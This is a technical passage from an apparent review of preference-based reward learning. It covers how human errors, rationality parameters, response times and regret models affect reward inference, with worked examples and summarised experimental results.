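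People agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An annotator who prefers a friendly answer to an accurate one may be making an error or expressing a taste, and sensible observers could disagree about which.

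### Inferring errors along with preferences

One way to use shared assumptions is to list plausible errors and use the data to choose among them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k at 1, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the person takes the $100 instead, because it is available at once and the $110, still a day away, is worth only $55.

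In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The same shop had a closer branch, so she took a poor route to a doughnut and also failed to reach the café. Her behaviour makes sense if she preferred the café from a distance and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

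The learner computes how probable the observed walk would be for many hypothetical people, each with their own rewards, beliefs, discounting and level of random noise. In one test, someone chose the doughnut chain twice and the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café. A version that allowed only random errors inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to compare this with, so they asked people. Of 50 participants, 54% (plus or minus 7 percentage points) thought the person preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Clearer evidence comes from 120 participants who saw a single walk after two earlier ones that suggested the person liked the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These results show that people and the learner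 make similar assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to use a better standard than human judgement.

The method avoids Theorem 1 by considering only a small family of planners, none of which aims for the worst outcome. If that family doesn't include the person's real error, the learner will attribute the error to something else.

### Learning the planner from data

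Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer rewards without listing the possible biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, whatever its biases were, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

Because of Theorem 1, they still needed some assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this does not rule out the reversed reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. One was that the learner knows the true rewards on some tasks and can study the person's errors there. The other was that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts by imitating an optimal planner and then adjusts to the data.

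They tested both on simulated people moving around small grid worlds. Some of these simulated people planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type came in two versions, with and without random noise in its actions. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the published results within each group gives:

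| Learner | People without random noise | People with random noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on logistic behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns planner and rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| The same network without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
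| Exact calculation that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The network without the near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards, but it was the best at predicting actions. For the optimal planner, it predicted 72% of actions in new grid worlds, compared with 64% for the network with the start. The experiment illustrates Theorem 1 by showing that a learner can predict behaviour well while being badly wrong about the reward behind it.

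Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that replacing an exact calculation with a network lowers performance by more than learning the planner raises it. The table supports this conclusion for people without random noise. With noise, both learning methods did much better than the exact calculation, which scored only 48% because it treated every random step as evidence of what the person wanted.

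### When errors carry information

If a learner knows exactly how a person errs, the errors can make it easier to infer what the person wants. Annotators who make logistic errors choose the worse of two answers less often when the gap in value between them is larger, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often they err. Choices made without error would show only which answer is better. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) extended this idea to demonstrations and to errors that are not random.

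One of their tests simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged calmly under some rewards and left the road to overtake under others. Watching this driver halved the learner's uncertainty, equivalent to narrowing four candidates down to two.

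Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments and told the learner which kind applied. Given enough data, seven of the eight led to better inferences than perfect rationality did for at least one level of severity. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. They also proved a result that applies directly to preference data, which is that in some choices between two actions, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while logistic behaviour reveals it completely.

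The benefit depends on having a roughly correct model of the person's errors. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every irrational person as logistic, its estimate of what the person wanted was sometimes worse than its starting guess, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far off to see. A logistic learner inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A roughly correct model often avoided this kind of mistake. Specifying the kind of irrationality without its severity was often enough to beat the logistic model, and so was assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the results do not show how often a developer could identify a real annotator's errors this well.

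People who are still learning what they like make a different sort of error. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that if an observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. If the person instead always chooses by the logistic rule, using reward estimates that become accurate over time, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, once their total is fixed. Here too, choices that keep some random error are more informative than choices that become perfect.

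### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. Both measure the mistake in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over the person's actions. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

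The discouraging result is an instability theorem, which covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human and any set of observed actions. It shows that there is always a true human policy that is arbitrarily close to the model and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value.

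In an example from Hong and colleagues, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on one number, θ, also between 0 and 1. Low actions are best when θ is near 0, and high actions are best when it is near 1. Suppose a person's θ is almost 0, but they are also drawn to an extremely narrow band of actions next to 1. If the learner observes an action of 1, it infers that θ is near 1. The band can be so narrow that the person almost never acts within it, which keeps the divergence tiny. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe.

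The encouraging result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. Then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Because the error is squared, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself. The assumption roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Ordinary behaviour can violate this. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

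They also derived bounds for particular biases, such as misjudging how the world responds to one's actions, but these are very loose. With the values from their grid-world tests (five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98), the bound on the divergence is 100,000 times the size of the misjudgement. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much a typical bias matters.

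In the grid worlds, simulated people underestimated either the chance of slipping or the value of later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The reward learner had to infer the pad's position. In each case, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred reward.

To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This was easier than a real application because the learner had to infer only one number and every change brought its model closer to the players'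 actual behaviour. A developer who revises a model of annotators does not know which changes will make it more accurate.

### The same question for comparisons

The proof of the instability theorem does not work for a choice between two answers. It depends on hiding a strong bias in a narrow band of actions, and two answers are too few to contain such a band. If the divergence is tiny, the true and assumed rates of choosing each answer must be nearly equal.

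When annotators almost always prefer one answer, a small change in how often they choose it can imply a large change in the estimated reward gap. Suppose annotators follow the logistic model except on 1% of pairs, where they guess, and the learner doesn't allow for guessing. A true gap of 1.10 is then estimated as 1.09, but a true gap of 6 is estimated as 4.9. With a gap of 6, annotators so rarely vote for the worse answer that a few guesses account for most of those votes, which lowers the estimate.

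The stability bound does cover comparisons, and it reflects this problem. For a single pair with an unknown gap, c in the logistic model is the smallest value of P(1 − P) over the gaps the learner allows. The multiplier 2/c is about 11 if gaps can't exceed 1.10, but about 800 if they can reach 6. The guessing annotators also violate the log-concavity assumption at gaps above roughly 2.6, because the logarithm of their chance of picking the worse answer levels off instead of continuing to fall.

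*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) directly analyses learning from comparisons when the learner has mistaken beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The labels follow the logistic model, and the learner's mistaken beliefs add a separate term to the error in the learned reward, on top of the usual sampling error.

The biases that Evans, Shah and Chan studied carry over less well to preference data, because short-sightedness and temptation distort plans, and an annotator choosing between two finished answers isn't making a plan. The general methods still apply, but a developer would need to model different errors.

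### Which errors a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which mistakes in a model of human behaviour are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the right order. They showed that a mistake is harmless if and only if the person behaves as the model would predict for someone whose reward ranks all policies in the same order as the person's own. Their framework covers any data that depend on a reward, including comparisons.

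If annotators have a β of 2 and the learner assumes 1, for instance, they behave like people with a β of 1 and doubled rewards. Doubling rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the logistic model is robust to this error. It isn't robust to a β of −1, which makes annotators behave like people with reversed rewards. It also isn't robust to extra noise in comparisons with answer A, because ignoring that noise can reverse the choice between B and the gamble.

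The result also requires that the model can reproduce the data exactly, which rules out many realistic errors. Suppose A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's, and B's is 1.10 higher than C's, but one label in five is a guess. Annotators then pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 82%. In a logistic model, rewards that fit the first two rates predict 84% for the third, so no rewards fit all three.

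In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) went on to measure the size of errors, and were much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They found that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure that error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by this measure but rank policies in opposite orders, or be far apart but rank them identically. Their own measure ignores the scale of the rewards and runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rankings are the same.

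Suppose 51% of annotators would pick A over B on merit, but a slight liking for longer answers reduces this to 49%. The inferred reward gap changes from 0.04 to −0.04. The squared distance between the gaps is only 0.0064, but Skalse and Abate's measure gives the maximum error of 1 because the order has reversed. If A and B are the only options, the squared distance is more useful, since a user who gets B instead of A loses only 0.04. Skalse and Abate's measure matters more when the learned reward will be used to make choices far from the original data, where a small error in the wrong direction can grow.

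Skalse and Abate also criticise the stability theorem for assuming strong log-concavity without establishing when it holds, and for assuming that a single reward fits the data best. They note that the second assumption fails in most real cases.

### Whether a learner can tell that its model is close

That second assumption is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour does not, in general, identify a reward. Hong and colleagues assume that someone who knew the true human model could identify the reward, and they ask how much harm a nearby model does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who does not know the true model, and their theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show whether an assumed model is close to the true one.

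The stability bound uses the divergence at the true reward, which the learner can't observe. Suppose B is better than A by 1.10 and annotators have a β of −1, so that 75% of them pick A. At the true reward, a logistic model with β set to 1 predicts that only 25% will. The divergence is 0.55, and the bound correctly allows for a large error. But the learner fits a reward that puts A ahead by 1.10, which predicts that 75% of annotators will pick A and matches the labels perfectly.

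Developers can look for annotators' errors on pairs where they already know which answer is better, much as one method from Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards. They then have to assume that annotators make the same kinds of errors on the remaining pairs. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

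## Giving less weight to less reliable judgements

A developer can use pairs with known answers to measure how reliable annotators are, and represent that reliability as β in the logistic model. If every label shares one β, its value does not affect the ranking of answers, since doubling β only halves the fitted rewards. But when a dataset mixes labels of unequal reliability, a single β distorts some reward gaps more than others, which rescaling the rewards cannot correct.

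Suppose hurried annotators with a β of 0.5 compare A with B in the bread example, careful annotators with a β of 2 compare B with C, and each group picks the better answer 75% of the time. A's true score is then 2.20 above B's, and B's is 0.55 above C's. A learner that sets β to 1 for everyone estimates both gaps at 1.10, so, as before, it ranks B above the gamble that produces A 40% of the time and C otherwise. The correct βs reverse that ranking, because the gamble's average score is 1.10 above C's, while B's score is only 0.55 above C's.

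The same problem arises when a learner combines comparisons with other kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan's framework treats comparisons, demonstrations and presses of the off switch as logistic choices guided by one reward. Someone may be good at comparing two driving routes but bad at steering. If the learner uses the same β for both, it treats clumsy steering as evidence of what the person wants.

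The value of β also matters when the learner starts with beliefs about the size of the rewards, because smaller rewards then can't compensate for a larger β. Suppose the learner believes that A and B differ by exactly 1, with a 90% probability that A is better, and an annotator picks B by mistake. The odds that A is better fall from 9 to 9 × exp(−β). The probability that A is better falls to 89% with β at 0.1, and to 77% with β at 1. With β at 5 it falls to 6%, so a single mistake overturns a well-founded belief.

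### Estimating β from a known reward

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much a good estimate of β helps. Most of their simulations used grids of tiles in four colours, and the reward assigned a value to each colour. They fixed the overall size of the rewards, which gave β a definite meaning. People could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or choose the point at which a moving robot should stop.

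To estimate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They scored the result by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to the best possible behaviour and 1 if it does no better than random movement. When people's choices were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default β of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

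Assuming too high a β did far more harm than assuming too low a value. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a proof that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also concentrates the learner's belief on fewer rewards, so the learner becomes more confident as well as more wrong. Assuming too low a β only slows learning from good choices.

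They also state that if a person never errs, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong. If A's true lead is 1 and β is 1, a lead of 2 fits a vote for A better, because it gives that vote a probability of 88% instead of 73%. For their argument, it is enough that a correct vote for A never favours a reward that puts B ahead, however low β is.

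They advise erring towards a low β when a good estimate isn't available. This is a drawback if the developer needs the rewards themselves. In the same simulations, too low a β left regret almost unchanged but made the estimated values of the colours less accurate.

### Fitting β to people with biases

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of a route, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about where their moves would take them. Each person followed the logistic rule with β set to 1 but applied it to distorted values, so no β described their behaviour exactly.

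Fitting β to demonstrations still helped with short-sightedness and with the focus on intense moments. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. Lowering β helps in such cases because it stops the learner from giving too much weight to each distorted choice.

Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β for an optimistic person varied from one reward to another, so an estimate made with known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. When the optimism was extreme, the logistic model fitted the behaviour about equally badly under every candidate reward, which made the candidates impossible to distinguish. Extreme short-sightedness caused a similar failure because the model fitted the behaviour equally well under many rewards.

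The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Comparing was easy, because participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials.

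The fitted β gave significantly better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Results for comparisons did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), because people answered almost perfectly. The study had only seven participants, too few to establish how large the benefit would be in general. The result for comparisons is also weak evidence about chatbot annotators, who have no list of what each quality of an answer is worth and can't work out the better answer by counting.

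That difference also makes the method harder to use. It requires people to give feedback as though they wanted a reward chosen by the researchers, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside a simple game.

### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on β. Even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback, demonstrations were more informative only at high values. At low values comparisons were more informative, although a comparison is a choice between two options and a demonstration is a choice among everything a person could do.

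Suppose someone who wants either warm answers or terse ones picks from ten candidates: one warm, one terse and eight that are neither. The kind they want is worth 1 to them, the other kind −1, and the neutral answers 0. At a β of 0.5, they pick a neutral answer 78% of the time, which gives no information about which kind they want. If they must choose between the warm answer and the terse one, every choice is informative. At a β of 5, choices from all ten are informative 95% of the time, so the two-way comparison has almost no advantage.

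Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when β is high and there are many things the person might want. A careful person's free choice can distinguish among many possible wants at once, while a comparison has only two possible results and may concern something the person doesn't care about.

A wrong β can therefore lead a learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the default of 1 for both made demonstrations look far more useful than they were. Correcting β when choosing what to ask was especially important there. Correcting β when interpreting the feedback mattered more in another simulation, where the default was too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable.

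Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions of which features are good. As they added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. They then combined all six, giving more weight to reward models with more certain predictions. In a task with a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback, but in a walking task it did no better than the average kind. A likely weakness is that a reward model trained on consistently biased feedback can be very certain, and so get too much weight.

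### Setting β for each comparison

One annotator can be reliable on some questions and not on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set a separate β for each label, based on a language model's estimate that the annotator's choice shows a cognitive bias. (Methods that estimate reliability for each annotator come later.)

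A well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda illustrates this kind of bias. People read that Linda is bright, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The language model, which acts as a judge, gives each choice a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a bias. The formula for β is:

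β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the score at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A score of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. Training uses the usual loss with this β inside it:

loss = −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, written with help from a psychologist and a medical data expert. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to two options, a sound answer and a biased one. They generated the labels without annotators, giving each question three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the sound answer, to imitate a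 population in which most people fall for the bias.

They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to score well on it. The resulting model gave the sound answer to 67.6% of held-out CogBias questions, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 did so only about 1.7% of the time, and random βs did no better. On BRU, the new method scored 49.2% and fixed βs scored 9–10%. The new method's gain of 8.3 percentage points over the original model on BRU was not statistically significant, with only 21 test questions.

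### Why one sound label can outweigh three biased ones

If the estimated reward gap starts at zero, an ordinary label first pushes it with a force of one half, and putting β inside the loss multiplies that force by β. The sound label therefore pushes with a force of β_s/2, and the three biased labels push the other way with a combined force of 3β_b/2. The gap settles on the side with the stronger initial push, so the sound answer wins only if:

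β_s > 3β_b

With a fixed β, β_s and β_b are equal and the biased answer always wins. Its lead is ln 3/β, which is 1.10 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1. Changing a fixed β changes the size of the lead but not the ranking, which is why none of the fixed values helped. If the judge gives the sound choice a score of 0.3 and the biased choice 0.5, β_s is about 20 times β_b, and the sound answer leads by about 2.6.

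The results for other mixtures of labels fit this calculation:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal numbers of labels, a fixed β should give a reward gap of zero, and the model did choose at close to chance. The new method performs worse as biased labels become more common, as expected if β_s is less than five times β_b on some questions.

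The calculation also shows why β must depend on the annotator's choice and not just on the question. Horter and colleagues tried a version for BRU in which β depended only on how likely the situation was to provoke a bias. Both answers to a question then had the same β, so three labels outweighed one, and the model gave the sound answer only 9.4% of the time. When β depended only on the choice, the figure was 54.6%.

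The position of the threshold also matters. If the judge scores the sound choice at 0.1 and the biased one at 0.3, it ranks them correctly, but both scores are below 0.40. The βs are then 1.00 and 0.95, and the biased choice wins. Well above the threshold, a difference of only 0.04 in score is enough to triple β.

### What the experiment can support

In effect, β measures how far the developer trusts a label, and the method does not describe how annotators choose. In a noise model, the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to one. Here they don't, because β depends on which answer the annotator picked. If the sound answer is ahead by 1 and the βs are 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives the sound choice a probability of 72% and the biased choice 49%. A low β also normally represents an annotator who guesses, but three out of four labels for the biased answer are not guesses.

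That trust comes from the judge. Every question in the main experiment had the same pattern of labels, so the judge supplied nearly all the information about which answer was sound. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random βs, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so it is unclear whether the annotators' labels added anything. They might add more in ordinary preference data, where most labels may be sound and the judge has to find the exceptions.

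On CogBias, the judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which tended to identify the wrong answer as the biased one for some biases. The researchers corrected this using 20 examples of each bias with known answers, reversing the judge's scores where necessary. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. After calibration, the judge ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly. On BRU, the much stronger ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking ranked 98% correctly without calibration.

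The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the rate of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the rate was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not lower the rate, but the model gave so few sound answers with a fixed β that the rate could hardly have fallen.

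They also tested a less accurate judge by adding random noise to its scores. Even when its accuracy fell to 57%, the average benefit to β on pairs it ranked correctly exceeded the average damage on pairs it ranked wrongly. This test compared values of β without training new models. By the calculation above, when biased labels are in the majority, the biased answer still ends up ahead in a pair that the judge ranks wrongly.

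Some evidence suggests that the method also improves answers to questions outside the training set. When a model trained on BRU answered CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information, 44.3% of its answers were sound, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Training on CogBias did not significantly change scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

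Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may save people effort, but developers should not unthinkingly pass them on to a model whose users may accept its answers with little question.

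This reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, where probability theory determines which answer is right. It is less convincing when an annotator prefers the friendly answer about bread, since no experiment shows whether that is a bias or a taste. A judge would still score the choice. That score would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the annotator could not dispute it.

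### Allowing for difficult questions

A β based only on the question can still be useful when the reward model learns from many questions at once. According to Horter and colleagues, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) lowered β on comparisons that seemed hard to judge, using signals such as clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of difficulty. Singhal and colleagues looked at whether the reward model became more sensitive to factual accuracy than to length.

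Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On the easy ones, 75% of annotators pick the accurate answer, but on the hard ones two thirds pick a well-written falsehood. A reward model that gives accuracy the same value on every question estimates that value at 0.17 if β is 1 for all labels. If β is 0.1 on the hard questions, the estimate rises to 1.00, close to the 1.10 estimated from the easy questions alone. The model then judges answers to hard questions using a value it learned mostly from easy ones. This works only if the developer can tell which questions are hard and people want accuracy equally on both kinds.

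### Response time as evidence of preference strength

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up over time with random fluctuations, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary on either side. The evidence moves towards A at an average speed equal to r_A − r_B. The distance to each boundary, a, represents caution. If P is the probability of choosing A, the model gives:

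P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a(r_A − r_B)))

average decision time = a(2P − 1) / (r_A − r_B)

The formula for P is the logistic model with β equal to 2a, so a cautious person has a high β. We can't separate β from the reward gap using choices alone, but we can if we also know the average decision time. Suppose 75% of choices in each of two groups favour A. If decisions in the first group take 1 unit of time on average, a is 1.05 and the reward gap is 0.52. If decisions in the second take 4 units, a is 2.10 and the gap is 0.26. The slower group was twice as cautious, so half the gap produced the same agreement. This calculation assumes that the random fluctuations are equally strong in both groups. If they differ, choices and times together still don't determine the scale of a and the reward gap.

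Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that response times help most when preferences are strong. Online shoppers skip nearly every product, so their choices hardly distinguish mild from strong dislike, but they skip faster when they strongly dislike a product. The researchers fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated further answers. A learner that used response times identified the participant's favourite option more reliably than one that used only choices.

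Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculated how much response times can help. When the learner uses only choices, its estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but when it also uses response times, the error grows only polynomially. Their formulas imply that, for the same precision, a learner without response times needs about 1.2 times as many labels for a pair on which 75% of people agree, and about 34 times as many for a pair on which 99.75% agree. These figures assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct. Their test on a large collection of AI-generated images used choices and response times simulated from that model, so it could not show whether real annotators follow it.

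In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) used response times to estimate the average preference of people who want different things, even if each person gives only one anonymous label. Their method works without a known value of a, but assumes that a is the same for everyone. They tested it on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, their method scored 0.998, and a logistic model without response times scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because the logistic model was already close, and the "right" direction was an average of logistic estimates for each person.

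Choosing between sums of money takes little reading, but an annotator who spends four minutes on two long answers may have found them equally good or may just read slowly. A learner should give a quick decision more weight if it came from a strong preference and less if the annotator clicked without reading. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies.

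*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid some of these problems by using only the order of response times. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster decisions. A naturally slow annotator therefore does not appear to have weak preferences. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the standard logistic model.

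This approach did not work when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Response time was not a useful sign of preference strength, even after they grouped comparisons by annotator and text length. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers on separate qualities and justify their choices. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so there has been little chance to test the approach on simpler tasks.

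Other signs of strength gave mixed results on the same data. Using annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points. With agreement, the method also matched the standard model's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed several annotators.

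## What people compare when they judge two clips of behaviour

Knowing how reliable an annotator is does not tell a learner what the annotator was judging. Annotators who train robots and game-playing systems usually compare two clips, each showing several steps of behaviour, and every step has its own reward. The standard model says that they add up the rewards in each clip and apply the logistic rule to the totals. With β at 1:

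P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the decisions in a clip instead. In their model, annotators compare regret, meaning how far each clip's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the system can expect from situation s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then:

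regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a van on a grid has to cross a river. It can move left onto a bridge, which is open 90% of the time, or right into a ford, which is passable 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting across and −1 for failing, and the task then ends. The average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the bridge and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for the ford. Choosing the ford therefore has a regret of 1.2, whether or not the van gets across.

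| Clip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, gets across | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge, finds it closed | −1 | 0 |
| Ford, gets across | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ford, gets stuck | −1 | 1.2 |

If annotators compare a lucky ford crossing with an unlucky attempt at the bridge, the summed-reward model predicts that 88% will pick the ford, while the regret model predicts that 77% will pick the bridge.

The models can also disagree when nothing depends on chance. Regret then equals V at the start of the clip, minus the clip's total reward, minus V at its end. On a grid where each move has a reward of −1, a clip of a van making two moves towards its destination and a clip of it making two moves away both total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. But the second clip leaves the van four moves further from the destination than the first does. The first clip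 has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of annotators will pick the first.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes a strong assumption, namely that annotators recognise good decisions and prefer them even when a bad decision turned out better.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to see which model fits real choices better. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a quiz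 about the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels.

On labels not used for fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither loss could have come close to zero, because participants could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

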